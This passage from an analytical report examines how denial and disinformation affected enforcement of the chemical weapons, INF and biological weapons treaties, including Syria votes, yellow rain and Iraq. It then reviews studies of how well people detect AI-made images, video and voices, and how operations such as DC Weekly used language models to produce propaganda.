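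British opinion was similar. In a YouGov poll in late August 2013, about a quarter of people supported Britain firing missiles from ships at military sites in Syria, and half opposed it. In another YouGov poll in April 2018, a few days after Douma, 22 per cent supported a cruise missile attack against the Syrian military and 43 per cent opposed it. Around 60 per cent of people in the 2018 poll believed that the Syrian government or its allies had carried out a chemical attack, and about one in twenty believed that they had not.

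The remaining third did not know. The competing stories, which had been circulating for only a few days, may have confused some of them, but many people say "don't know" to any question about a distant war. YouGov also ran the poll before the OPCW leaks of 2019, which gave the campaign its most persuasive material.

Stewart's claim could still be true in a weaker form. Disinformation might have made people tired of the subject without changing their view of who carried out the attacks. Outcry depends on how strongly people feel and for how long, and a poll on whether Assad was guilty doesn't measure whether a voter cared enough to write to an MP. The polls don't support the stronger version, in which the public opposed punishing Syria because it was unsure what Syria had done.

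### The votes that Russia blocked

Stewart's argument conflicts with her concession in the case of the Security Council, where Russia vetoed a series of draft resolutions on chemical weapons in Syria in 2017 and 2018.

| Date | What the draft would have done | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2017 | Impose sanctions over earlier gas attacks and ban helicopter sales to Syria | 9 | 3 | 3 |
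| 12 April 2017 | Condemn the Khan Sheikhoun attack and demand cooperation with investigators | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 24 October 2017 | Renew the Joint Investigative Mechanism | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 November 2017 | Renew the Joint Investigative Mechanism on revised terms | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 17 November 2017 | Keep it going for 30 more days | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 April 2018 | Create a new attributing body after Douma | 12 | 2 | 1 |

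All six drafts had the nine votes they needed and would have passed without the veto. If denial had been persuading undecided members, some drafts should have fallen below nine votes, but only the sanctions draft came close. It was also the only draft that would have imposed a penalty, and both Russia and China vetoed it. Governments were evidently more willing to vote for an inquiry than for a punishment, which may be because a punishment requires more certainty or because it would do more damage to relations with Moscow and Damascus.

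The order of events makes it easier to judge why Russia ended the Joint Investigative Mechanism. Russia voted to create the team in 2015 and to renew it in 2016, after the team had already blamed Syrian forces for some chlorine attacks. Russia first vetoed a renewal in October 2017, two days before the team was due to report on the Khan Sheikhoun attack, and its ambassador said that members ought to read the report before voting. That was reasonable, but Russia vetoed the renewal twice more after reading the report, which blamed Syria.

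Russia had some legitimate criticisms. The investigators had not visited Khan Sheikhoun, which rebels controlled, because of the danger, and they had relied on samples that other people had collected. But if the method had been Russia's only concern, it would have had little reason to refuse a 30-day extension, which would have left time to argue about it. Russia was protecting an ally and would almost certainly have used its veto however good the evidence was, and the criticisms gave it a public justification.

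Russia used denial to justify its veto, but it was the veto that left no one responsible for attributing the Douma attack. This is the clearest case in which enforcement lost a whole step.

### The votes that nobody could veto

The OPCW gives a rough comparison, because its members heard the same claims about the same attacks but decided under a different rule, a two-thirds majority. In June 2018, less than three months after Douma and in the year when false claims about Syria peaked, they voted 82 to 24 for a new team to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. The campaign failed by a wide margin there, since 35 of the 82 supporters would have had to abstain to defeat the proposal.

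The attempted murder of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury that March also helped the proposal. Britain had called for the special session over both this attack and the use of gas in Syria. European governments therefore wanted an OPCW that could name culprits for their own reasons as well as for Syria's victims. Only 106 of the Convention's 193 members voted yes or no, while the rest abstained, stayed away or did not vote. Some of them may have used doubt as an excuse, but small states also skip OPCW votes because they have few diplomats in The Hague.

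Between June 2018 and April 2021 the campaign gained leaked documents and the support of former OPCW employees who publicly disputed the Douma findings. Even so, when governments voted in April 2021 to suspend Syria's rights, the number in favour rose to 87 and the number against fell to 15 compared with the June 2018 vote, which suggests that the campaign had not weakened their resolve. The comparison is imperfect because the two votes were on different questions. By 2021 the new team had blamed the Syrian air force for attacks in 2017, and Syria had missed a deadline to account for its weapons. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) quotes the OPCW's reasons for the suspension, which were the confirmed use of chemical weapons and Syria's "failure to declare the full scope" of its programme. A government that still doubted the Douma findings could have voted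 for suspension because of the incomplete declaration alone.

The 34 abstentions are the best evidence in this record for Stewart's argument, since doubt would have given those governments a respectable reason not to take sides. But a government would also have abstained if it simply wanted to keep good relations with Russia, or if it thought suspension would make Syria less cooperative.

The suspension achieved little as a punishment while Assad was in power, because Syria did not respond by opening its hidden sites. Naharnet reports that Assad's government had declared 26 locations and that the OPCW came to believe there were about 100 more. Syria's behaviour changed because a rebel offensive overthrew Assad in December 2024, not because anyone had won the argument over who had used gas. After the new government let inspectors in, the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus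 in July 2026. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026) reports that Qatar submitted the text and 66 other states co-sponsored it.

### After the weapons turned up

In May 2026 Syrian teams and OPCW inspectors found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin, The National reported. They also found hexamine, which Assad's forces had used to stabilise sarin. Some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta. Nobody had declared any of this to the OPCW.

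Russia's position hardly changed. Its delegate told the Security Council on 4 June that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. The United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons* records that he also told the organisation's supporters to "cool their ardour" and asked for a careful, depoliticised check of the findings. Some caution was justified. Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, led the insurgents who overthrew Assad, so his government has an obvious interest in blaming its predecessor. Colombia's ambassador, who had no quarrel with the OPCW, also stressed the need to secure the sites so that nobody could lose or alter evidence.

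The United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a machine-made transcript of a September meeting, records that the Russian delegate welcomed the return of Syria's rights and praised the new government's cooperation. But he said Russia still had reasonable doubts about blaming Assad's government for the newly found weapons. He argued that armed groups had controlled much of Syria during the war and that the Islamic State had used chemical weapons. International investigators had blamed the Islamic State for some attacks. However, armed groups without aircraft have little use for aerial bombs, and the American delegate said that the items inspectors were then destroying included M4000 aerial bombs, similar to those used at Khan Sheikhoun.

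Russia's arguments changed as the evidence grew. In 2018 its officials disputed whether gas had been used at all, and by 2023 they were mainly disputing the investigators' right to judge. New evidence can refute a claim that the cylinder on the bed was a prop, but not the claim that the OPCW has no authority to decide the matter, because that is a position about law and politics. This is why finding the weapons did not change Russia's mind, and why other governments acted without waiting for Russia to agree.

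### Arrests and trials

Criminal prosecution was the slowest form of enforcement, and its main obstacles were Assad's immunity as president and the difficulty of arresting him. French investigators opened an inquiry in 2021 into gas attacks on Adra, Douma and Ghouta in August 2013, and judges issued a warrant for Assad in November 2023, while he was still president. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld it in June 2024. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *4 July 2025 Hearing before the Cour de cassation* (2025) explains that France's highest court then had to decide whether a head of state has personal immunity from a foreign court. The court ruled that he does and annulled the warrant. Assad had lost office by then, so French magistrates could issue a new one, and they did so that summer, according to *Assad targeted by new French arrest warrant*. He remains out of reach in Russia. French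 judges twice found the evidence strong enough to order his arrest, so the years of denial do not seem to have swayed them.

Nobody could arrest suspects inside Syria until the government fell. By May 2026 the new authorities had detained 18 people suspected of working on the chemical programme, including several former major generals. Al-Bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects as Russia mocks renewed investigation efforts* (2026) reports that at least four of them were already on European, British or American sanctions lists, so those governments had identified them years before they could be arrested. Police also caught a former air force commander, Jayez al-Moussa, and a former general whom they suspect of a role in the Ghouta attack. Al Arabiya English (2026) reports another arrest in July, a week after the OPCW restored Syria's rights.

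On 11 August 2026 a court in Damascus sentenced Assad to death in his absence, along with his brother Maher and seven others. The case was about the killing and torture of protesters in 2011 and did not include chemical weapons. Just Security's *A Sentence in Damascus and An Accused in Moscow* (2026) calls the verdict a milestone but objects that a death sentence after a trial without the accused raises serious doubts about fairness. Human Rights Watch (2026) questions whether Syria's legal system can deliver independent and impartial justice. In September Syria's ambassador told the Security Council that his government was preparing its first court hearing on the use of chemical weapons. If those proceedings are unfair, Assad's defenders could point to real faults instead of inventing them.

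The campaign may have done more harm to these court cases than to any vote. If a witness denied the attack on television in 2018 and confirms it in 2026, a defence lawyer will point out the contradiction, even if the witness can explain that intelligence officers forced him to lie. The two cylinders from Douma, which were evidence, are also gone. The same government was responsible for the coercion, the lost evidence and the online stories, though the stories caused neither problem.

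### What doubt may have changed

The denials did not prevent detection. The Fact-Finding Mission confirmed chlorine attacks in 2014 and, in 2019, confirmed chlorine at Douma. Syria and Russia slowed the inspectors down, but mainly by controlling access to the sites. Attribution suffered more. Russia's veto shut down the team that could name culprits, leaving a gap of seven months, and the denials gave Russia a technical excuse for the veto. The replacement team then had to spend much effort answering claims that the attacks were staged. The military penalties and the suspension went ahead regardless.

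Doubt most plausibly weakened enforcement in collective decisions, which depend on governments that have little at stake and can abstain without consequence. The effect on each government would be small but could still add up, for instance by keeping members from asking for tougher measures than the loss of a vote. This is a narrower claim than Stewart's, which is that disinformation let Syria escape. The record fits better with the view that Syria escaped mainly because of the veto and the fear of fighting Russia, and that disinformation made inaction easier to defend.

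The events in Syria alone can't settle whether the denials stopped governments from acting. The governments that spread the denials also cast the veto, blocked the roads and threatened the witnesses, and there is no Syrian case in which one happened without the others. Comparing the Security Council with the OPCW helps, because the same claims were made in both but the voting rules differed. The comparison shows that Russia's veto was enough to block action, but not whether more governments would have pressed for action without the denial campaign. CSIS believes the campaign was effective, but warns that the impact of disinformation on arms control is hard to measure and that a claim can reach many people without changing any policy.

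The private instructions that governments sent to the delegations that abstained in 2021 would be more useful than any public explanation. Drafts in which officials weighed the OPCW's findings against their country's ties with Russia would be especially useful. Foreign ministries rarely release such papers until decades later.

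## Have denial and false accusation damaged other arms treaties?

In Syria the accusers were right and could publish much of their evidence. In other arms disputes, the accusers kept their proof secret or turned out to have none, and one accusation was itself disinformation.

### A missile the United States would not name

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and destroyed more than 2,600 of them. In July 2014 the US State Department announced that Russia had broken the treaty with a new cruise missile. It did not publish the missile's name or an account of the tests.

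In November 2018 Dan Coats, who oversaw the American intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence, said Russia had exploited an exception in the treaty (ODNI, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*). The treaty let a country test a missile over a banned distance from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to base the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia first tested the missile, the 9M729, from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Either test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher.

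To prove this, the United States had to show that the same missile had flown in both tests. It knew this from secret monitoring, and publishing the details might have taught Russia how to hide the next violation. Russian officials denied the violation, accused the United States of violations of its own and asked for more information. Coats thought they wanted to learn how the Americans had caught them, but an innocent government would have asked for the same details, so outsiders could not tell from the request whether Russia was guilty. CSIS reports that Moscow also treated the lack of proof as evidence that it was complying.

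The Diplomat (2018) reports that an American official confirmed the missile's name in December 2017. Russia then admitted that the missile existed but denied that it could fly a banned distance. Russia's countercharges concerned armed drones, the target missiles used in missile defence tests, and a launcher that the United States had installed on land in Romania. The launcher complaint was the most serious because American warships fire cruise missiles from the same type of launcher.

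CSIS counts Russian disinformation among the influences on the collapse of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, but there is clearer evidence that denial gave Russia time. By late 2018 Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile that the United States said violated the treaty, and the American disclosure did not persuade it to give them up. NATO's foreign ministers declared Russia in material breach that December, but American officials had been briefing the allies in private since early 2014, so the public explanation may not have been what convinced them. The treaty's only forum for such disputes was a commission made up of the parties themselves, which stalled after the United States called a meeting in November 2016. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019.

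Russian officials were still denying the violation in December 2022. NATO governments consider it established, but the public has to take much of the case on trust. Coats described the tests without giving their dates, tracking data or images.

### A false charge through the proper channel

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can request a consultative meeting under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. In 2022 Russia did both, accusing the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, describes this as the escalation of a low-level campaign Russia had run for a decade.

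The laboratories did exist. In the 1990s the United States set up a programme to secure weapons, materials and expertise left over from the Soviet Union, and 46 Ukrainian facilities had received money or technical help from it. These facilities tracked diseases and developed diagnostic tests and medical treatments. Sundelson, Gronvall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diplomacy disrupted* that Russia had itself benefited from the programme for years.

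At the meeting in Geneva in September 2022, Russia cited an American patent that it said could be used for biological warfare, microbe collections that it thought did not match Ukraine's common diseases, a Turkish drone that could spray aerosol, and the American funding. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) records that 89 members met in private and reached no consensus on the outcome. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, read the published statements and found that only Russia alleged a violation. Forty-two states rejected the charge, eight said that Russia had raised questions the accused should answer, twelve took no side and 25 were silent.

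Russia then asked the Security Council to set up a commission of all fifteen Council members to investigate and report within 28 days. On 2 November, two members voted for the proposal, three voted against it, and ten abstained. Lentzos warns against reading the vote as close, since thirteen members thought the allegations lacked evidence.

The false charge persuaded almost nobody, but it still did some harm. Later that month the members met for their review conference, which takes place only once every five years. Sundelson and colleagues listened to all the available recordings and found that delegates spent 185 minutes on the Russian allegations and related matters, only 5.47 per cent of the recorded time. A greater loss was the Final Declaration, the part of the closing document in which members normally review how the treaty has worked. Russia insisted on a statement that its concerns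 remained unresolved, while the United States and Ukraine would accept only a mention that Russia had used the two procedures. The conference works by consensus, so the president cut the whole section. Russia also cited its allegations when it dismissed a proposal from France, Senegal and Togo for a website where countries could share biosafety practices, though it might have found another reason to block the proposal.

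A Russian delegate argued that the claims "persist and require resolution" because there was no consensus. But Russia could block consensus by itself, so no answer from Ukraine or the United States could settle the claims without Russia's agreement. At the OPCW, by contrast, members could outvote Russia with a two-thirds majority.

American rebuttals did not reach far either. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that funded the laboratories, published fact sheets and videos, but CSIS says that the disinformation spread more widely on social media and that many Americans did not believe the fact sheets. CSIS gives no figures, but it offers a plausible explanation, that the agency was defending itself and few influential outsiders vouched for it. Meanwhile, American commentators such as Tucker Carlson were repeating the Russian claims.

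In June 2026 Russia gained help from Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing US director of national intelligence, who said she had evidence that the United States had funded more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries and that powerful people had covered this up. Her announcement, *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (ODNI, 2026), does not allege that any laboratory made weapons. In *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*, Raymond (2026) checked the documents behind the announcement and found no mention of 120 laboratories or of gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter microbes to mimic possible mutations.

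The evidence consisted of four slides, two of them from a Russian disinformation briefing, according to the biodefence newsletter Pandora Report (2026). The newsletter adds that Gabbard had earlier denied that the Syrian air force dropped sarin on Khan Sheikhoun. A week after the announcement, Russia's Defence Ministry cited it as further evidence that Ukraine had broken the treaty, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). If the newsletter is right about the slides, some of the American evidence Russia cited came from Russia itself.

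Russia still maintains the charge, and no international body has upheld it. Talks on strengthening the treaty have made little progress. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the August session adopted only a brief procedural report. The United States also contributed to the treaty's weakness by blocking a plan for verification in 2001.

### Accusers who were wrong

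The United States also made a poorly supported accusation. On 13 September 1981 the secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Southeast Asia with poisons made by fungi (Tucker 2001, *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*). American reports listed about 400 attacks. Many of the witnesses were Hmong, a highland people from Laos, some of whom had fought on the American side in the Vietnam War. They described a yellow substance that fell like rain and handed in leaves and bark with yellow spots. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported finding these poisons in some samples.

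In *The Yellow Rain Affair*, Meselson and Robinson (2008), two leading critics of the charge, explain how the evidence failed. Matthew Meselson is a Harvard biologist, and Julian Perry Robinson was a British specialist in chemical weapons, unconnected with the Piers Robinson of the Syria dispute. In January 1982 a British government scientist found that a sample was mostly pollen. American officials replied that the weapon's makers had added it to carry the poison into people's lungs. But Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots had the same mixture. Thomas Seeley, a bee researcher at Yale, concluded that the spots were bee faeces. In March 1984 he, Meselson and a Thai colleague saw wild honeybees, flying almost too high to notice, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over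 an acre or more.

The toxin findings also proved unreliable. The Minnesota laboratory had previously handled large amounts of the same toxins, so it could have contaminated the samples. The US Army's own laboratory tested 251 environmental samples from the alleged attacks and found no toxins, and British, Swedish and French laboratories also found none. Officials who defended the charge said that the toxins had decayed before these tests. Meselson and Robinson answer that the pure toxins are stable and that no experiment had shown such decay under the laboratories' storage conditions.

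A team from the Defense and State departments then spent three years in Thailand checking the testimony. One man who had claimed to see gas attacks on a village told the team that he had only heard about them. In November 1985 the team told Washington that the information on attacks against the Hmong was too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions. The government never publicly acknowledged this finding, and critics learned of it from declassified telegrams. According to *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987), the administration repeated the accusation in its reports to Congress on Soviet treaty violations, from the first in 1984 to the one in 1987.

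Haig's officials probably believed the charge at first, which would make it an honest error. But the government repeated it while keeping its own team's doubts secret, which is harder to excuse. The Soviet Union was violating the biological weapons treaty in those years through a secret programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992, so the Americans were right to suspect a violation but relied on the wrong evidence.

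The United States has never withdrawn the yellow rain accusation. Most scientists accept that the spots were bee faeces, but some Hmong refugees still say that aircraft poisoned them, and a few researchers defended the charge in the 2000s. Bee faeces account for the samples but do not rule out an attack that left no sample, though nobody has produced good evidence of such an attack.

The claims about Iraq had far worse consequences. On 5 February 2003 US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had chemical weapons and mobile laboratories for making biological ones. The story of the laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making it up. In March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not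 authentic. UN inspectors had found no stockpiles and wanted more time, but the United States and Britain invaded that month. An American search team concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

Iraq's denials were largely true, but few governments believed them because Iraq had lied to inspectors in the 1990s and could not document everything it had destroyed. The invasion then damaged the accusers' credibility too, and the memory of it influenced the British vote of 2013 and Assad's Western defenders.

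Hardly anyone now argues that Iraq had usable stockpiles in 2003, although American troops found old shells from before 1991. People still dispute whether leaders lied or misjudged the intelligence. Britain's official inquiry, led by John Chilcot, found in 2016 that the government had presented its judgements with more certainty than the intelligence justified.

### Should a treaty punish false claims?

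CSIS proposes that future arms agreements require members to raise concerns about disinformation through an official commission or another agreed channel. Claims made elsewhere could count as violations. This would discourage a government from campaigning in the media while avoiding questions from experts.

But the rule would not have stopped Russia's accusation against Ukraine, which Russia took to the treaty's own meeting. It could have penalised Coats, who explained the missile violation to journalists rather than to the INF Treaty's commission. It could also have slowed the correction of the yellow rain error. The rule would not have bound Harvard biologists, but it would have bound the government laboratories in Britain, Canada and Australia that helped to show the samples were pollen. Officials who feared a penalty would have had a reason to keep such findings quiet, and the error would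 have lasted longer.

Suppressing a claim can also make it more attractive later. Macias (2026), reporting for Fox News, writes that Gabbard argued her documents validated concerns others had dismissed as misinformation. Any critics who had denied that American-funded laboratories existed at all would have made her argument easier, because the false part of the Russian story was that the laboratories made weapons.

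Dissenters make mistakes too. In the 1980s Meselson found plausible the Soviet claim that tainted meat had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk. In 1992 Russia let him bring a team there. They interviewed victims' families, mapped where people had been when they fell ill, and showed that the anthrax had leaked from a military laboratory.

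## How good and how cheap is AI-made false evidence?

The officials who denied the Syrian attacks worked almost entirely without AI. They had to frighten real people into being false witnesses, and to get false footage they had to film it or reuse existing footage. Synthetic evidence means images, video, audio, documents or data that somebody makes or alters with AI and presents as a record of real events. It removes part of this work, but how much depends on whether people believe it.

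### Photographs and video

Photographs of damage are close to what weapons inspectors work with, and people are bad at spotting fake ones. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) collected 200 genuine pictures of the kind that people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, storm damage and receipts. Six image generators produced a fake counterpart of each, and 136 members of the public judged which pictures were real. They were right 64.8 per cent of the time overall, but only 48.5 and 51 per cent of the time on the two strongest generators, Gemini 3 Pro Image and Flux 2 Max, which is no better than guessing.

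Portraits seem to be easier to judge. In the data that *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) draws on, people judged about 85 per cent of them correctly, though accuracy dropped to 65.9 per cent among people in their sixties. The fakes came from older generators, ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. People are also more used to looking at faces than at cracks in walls, so the subject may explain part of the difference.

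*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to war footage. It used 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies, and about 16,000 fake clips of the same scenes made by nine video generators. Twenty reviewers, who did not know where a clip came from, called it real, generated or uncertain. They correctly identified 60.3 per cent of the fakes, but only 45.1 per cent of those from Kling and 40.7 per cent of those from Seedance 2.0, two commercial generators. They also called genuine footage generated 22.8 per cent of the time. For 633 of the fakes, all five people who judged the clip called it real. The test covered only the picture, and Seedance 2.0 can now add matching sound.

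Results were similar for calmer subject matter. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants correctly judged 62.5 per cent of the clips as real or AI-made. On average they predicted their own scores almost exactly, but those who were overconfident about individual clips were more willing to share the clips with family and friends. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, found 60 per cent accuracy among 87 people, who often mistook real nature scenes for AI.

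All these participants knew that some of the material was fake and were looking for it. Someone scrolling through war news may not be, so the scores may overstate how well ordinary viewers spot fakes. But ordinary viewers also have help that the participants lacked, such as other footage of the same place or a fact-checker's reply.

None of these studies measured what a convincing fake costs. But if university researchers can produce 1,200 fake photographs or 16,000 fake videos for an experiment, the price is unlikely to stop a government, or even a determined individual. The price is probably still falling. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a survey of image generators and false visual evidence, cites a June report on what was then Google's cheapest image model.

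### Voices, documents and satellite images

An intercepted conversation, unlike a photograph of a crater, can show who ordered an attack. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that listeners judged an AI copy of a voice to be the same speaker about 80 per cent of the time. They recognised AI voices as AI only about 60 per cent of the time.

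Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged genuine recordings and fakes from 138 speech systems. Players caught 71.2 per cent of the fakes, almost as many as in a 2021 version of the game, but accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent. They caught only 61.3 per cent of the fakes from commercial systems. The players were volunteers who learned the right answer after every clip, and their scores improved with practice, so the general public might do worse. In a small test reported in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners scored below chance on 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls.

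There is less evidence on forged documents. The photograph test included receipts and invoices as one of its ten categories, but a receipt is very different from a military order. AI can imitate the language and layout of an official letter. The contents still have to agree with other records, and investigators exposed the Niger uranium documents in 2003 by checking for this. One document bore the name of a minister who had left office years earlier. A careful forger could avoid that mistake, but could not put a matching copy in the supposed sender's archive unless the forger was the government that ran it.

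The experiments above did not cover satellite images, which may be the easiest to pass off because so few people know what a genuine one looks like. Symeon Papadopoulos, a media verification researcher at the Greek institute CERTH, told DW's *Fact check* (2026) that if somebody changes a small detail in one, "most likely nobody will notice". Brady Africk, an open-source intelligence analyst, said people wrongly assume that because these images are hard to capture, they must be hard to fake. Faking them does not require AI. Russia published false satellite images after a Malaysian airliner was shot down over Ukraine in 2014. Africk thinks the problem is getting worse.

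### Accounts that hold conversations

Some of the fake accounts that spread claims about Syria could be identified because they posted identical sentences. A language model can word each post differently and reply to people who respond. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses AI-Powered Telegram Bots to Shape Public Opinion* describes accounts that changed their message with the news. After the 2024 terrorist attack on Moscow's Crocus City concert hall, they defended the Russian security services and joined the dispute over attribution by blaming Ukraine.

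Running such accounts does not require a large organisation. According to *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), models small enough to run on ordinary computers can keep a consistent personality across many conversations, although that consistency may also help defenders recognise them. Accounts and their activity can also be bought. In 2025 NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, bought fake engagement on seven large platforms. According to Small Wars Journal, it got more than 100,000 interactions from over 30,000 fake accounts, with little detection. Bought likes make a post look popular, but they are not evidence that anyone has read it.

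### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best measurement of AI's effect on a real campaign comes from DC Weekly, a website that a Russian influence operation disguised as an American news outlet. The BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it in December 2023. By then, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues had saved nearly everything on the site, as they report in *Generative propaganda* (2025).

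Until 20 September 2023 the operators copied stories, largely from RT and the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit, and replaced the outlet's name with their own. From that day the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published elsewhere, now mainly by Fox News and Russian state media. The operators also forgot to delete some of the language model's notes. One named OpenAI's GPT-3, and another described the article's tone as critical of American support for Ukraine.

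The switch let the researchers compare the same site with and without AI, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. With AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busiest stretch without it. Wack and colleagues chose that stretch because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, which would have exaggerated the effect. The articles also covered a wider mix of topics, with the researchers' measure of diversity rising from 0.29 to 0.45. The measure rose regardless of how many topics they assumed.

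To test whether quality had suffered, they randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 Americans. Each person read an article, then rated how much they agreed with its main claim and how credible they found the site. People who read an article from either period agreed with its claim substantially more than people who had not read it. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers of both sets found the site equally credible.

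This evidence comes from one site, and something besides the use of AI may have changed in September 2023, such as the number of people working on it. The operation's costs are unknown, so the increase in output is only indirect evidence that AI made articles cheaper. The model was also old by 2026 standards. The AI articles were still about as persuasive as the ones they replaced, which is a good result for the operators because the earlier articles were copied from professional writers.

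DC Weekly was effective because it looked like a real newspaper, though, not because it published so much. Most of its articles were there to create that appearance, and the operators used this cover to spread more than a dozen invented stories, including one in which President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Members of the US Congress and tens of thousands of social media posts repeated that story. The study doesn't test whether AI made the invented stories any better, but it suggests that AI makes an outlet easy to replace, because the operators quickly set up several similar sites after DC Weekly was exposed.

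Russia's earlier operations needed far more people. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that the Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height in 2016. DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months that Wack and colleagues studied. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the agency's staff wrote original posts and ran fake personas, while DC Weekly mostly copied or rewrote other people's work.

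### Fakes in the wars with Iran

Alimardani and Rigot (2026) report in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that Iranians received AI-made emergency alerts and false official messages alongside genuine ones during the Israeli attacks of June 2025. They do not say who made them. The best-documented fake of that war was a video of an explosion at the gate of Evin prison in Tehran, which Israel bombed on 23 June. A network of false accounts posted it that day, and Israel's foreign minister shared it. Journalists questioned the clip within days, but it took until October for Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, to conclude that an Israeli government agency or its contractor had most probably run the network.

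The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. By 2 March, PolitiFact's *These videos don’t show US strikes in Iran and counterattacks* had identified some supposed strike footage as AI-generated and some as old.

The *Tehran Times*, an English-language newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted two satellite images that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian strike. DW counted more than 950,000 views. The "before" image showed a US naval base in Bahrain and matched a Google Earth picture from February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles. In the "after" image, buildings had changed shape. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that Google's detection tool found the hidden watermark that Google's AI leaves in its pictures. Misbar and BBC Verify also debunked the claim, and the AI Incident Database's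 *Tehran Times* entry credits the news agency AFP and the fact-checkers at Factnameh. The database dates the incident to 28 February, and AFP's report, *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026), appeared on 9 March. It is unclear whether the newspaper's own staff altered the image.

Iran had in fact hit the Bahrain base, and genuine satellite pictures show the damage. The newspaper had published false evidence of a real attack and named the wrong country.

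Another account posted a fake photograph of a wrecked American early-warning radar in Qatar on 3 March. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, compared it with satellite images of the real radar, which looks quite different, and a copy of her article was circulating by the next day. Somebody else opened an X account in January impersonating MizarVision, a Shanghai company that analyses satellite images. The account used the company's logo and posted a picture of burning oil tanks in Qatar with nearly identical plumes of smoke. The real company had warned in February that any X account under its name was false.

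Fakes also came from the highest level of government. On 30 August President Trump posted video of explosions on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, saying it was "being blown to smithereens". The United States and Iran had exchanged fire hours earlier, for the first time since July. *Trump posts AI video of Iran's Kharg in 'smithereens'* (Stewart and Lawder, Reuters, 2026) reported within hours that detection software showed the clip was probably synthetic and that there was no sign of an attack. The reporters could not yet tell whether the post was a threat. Al-Monitor (2026) later reported that there had been no attack and that Iran had called the post "laughable".

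Some fakes depicted real atrocities. In April 2026 Eyal Yakoby, a pro-Israel commentator, posted an AI image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran as a picture of the Iranian government's killing of protesters that January. A BBC Verify journalist and the British charity Full Fact exposed it as fake, according to Alimardani and Rigot.

Fact-checkers caught several of these images by comparing them with genuine ones. Bases, oil terminals and radar stations are large, fixed and often photographed from above. Comparison became harder during the war, when many commercial satellite companies restricted their sharpest images to prevent their use in targeting. The disputed video from Douma showed the inside of an underground hospital in a besieged town, where no satellite or passing photographer could have provided another view. A good fake of such a place would probably take longer to expose than the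 fake image of the Qatar radar did.

### What AI would have changed in Syria

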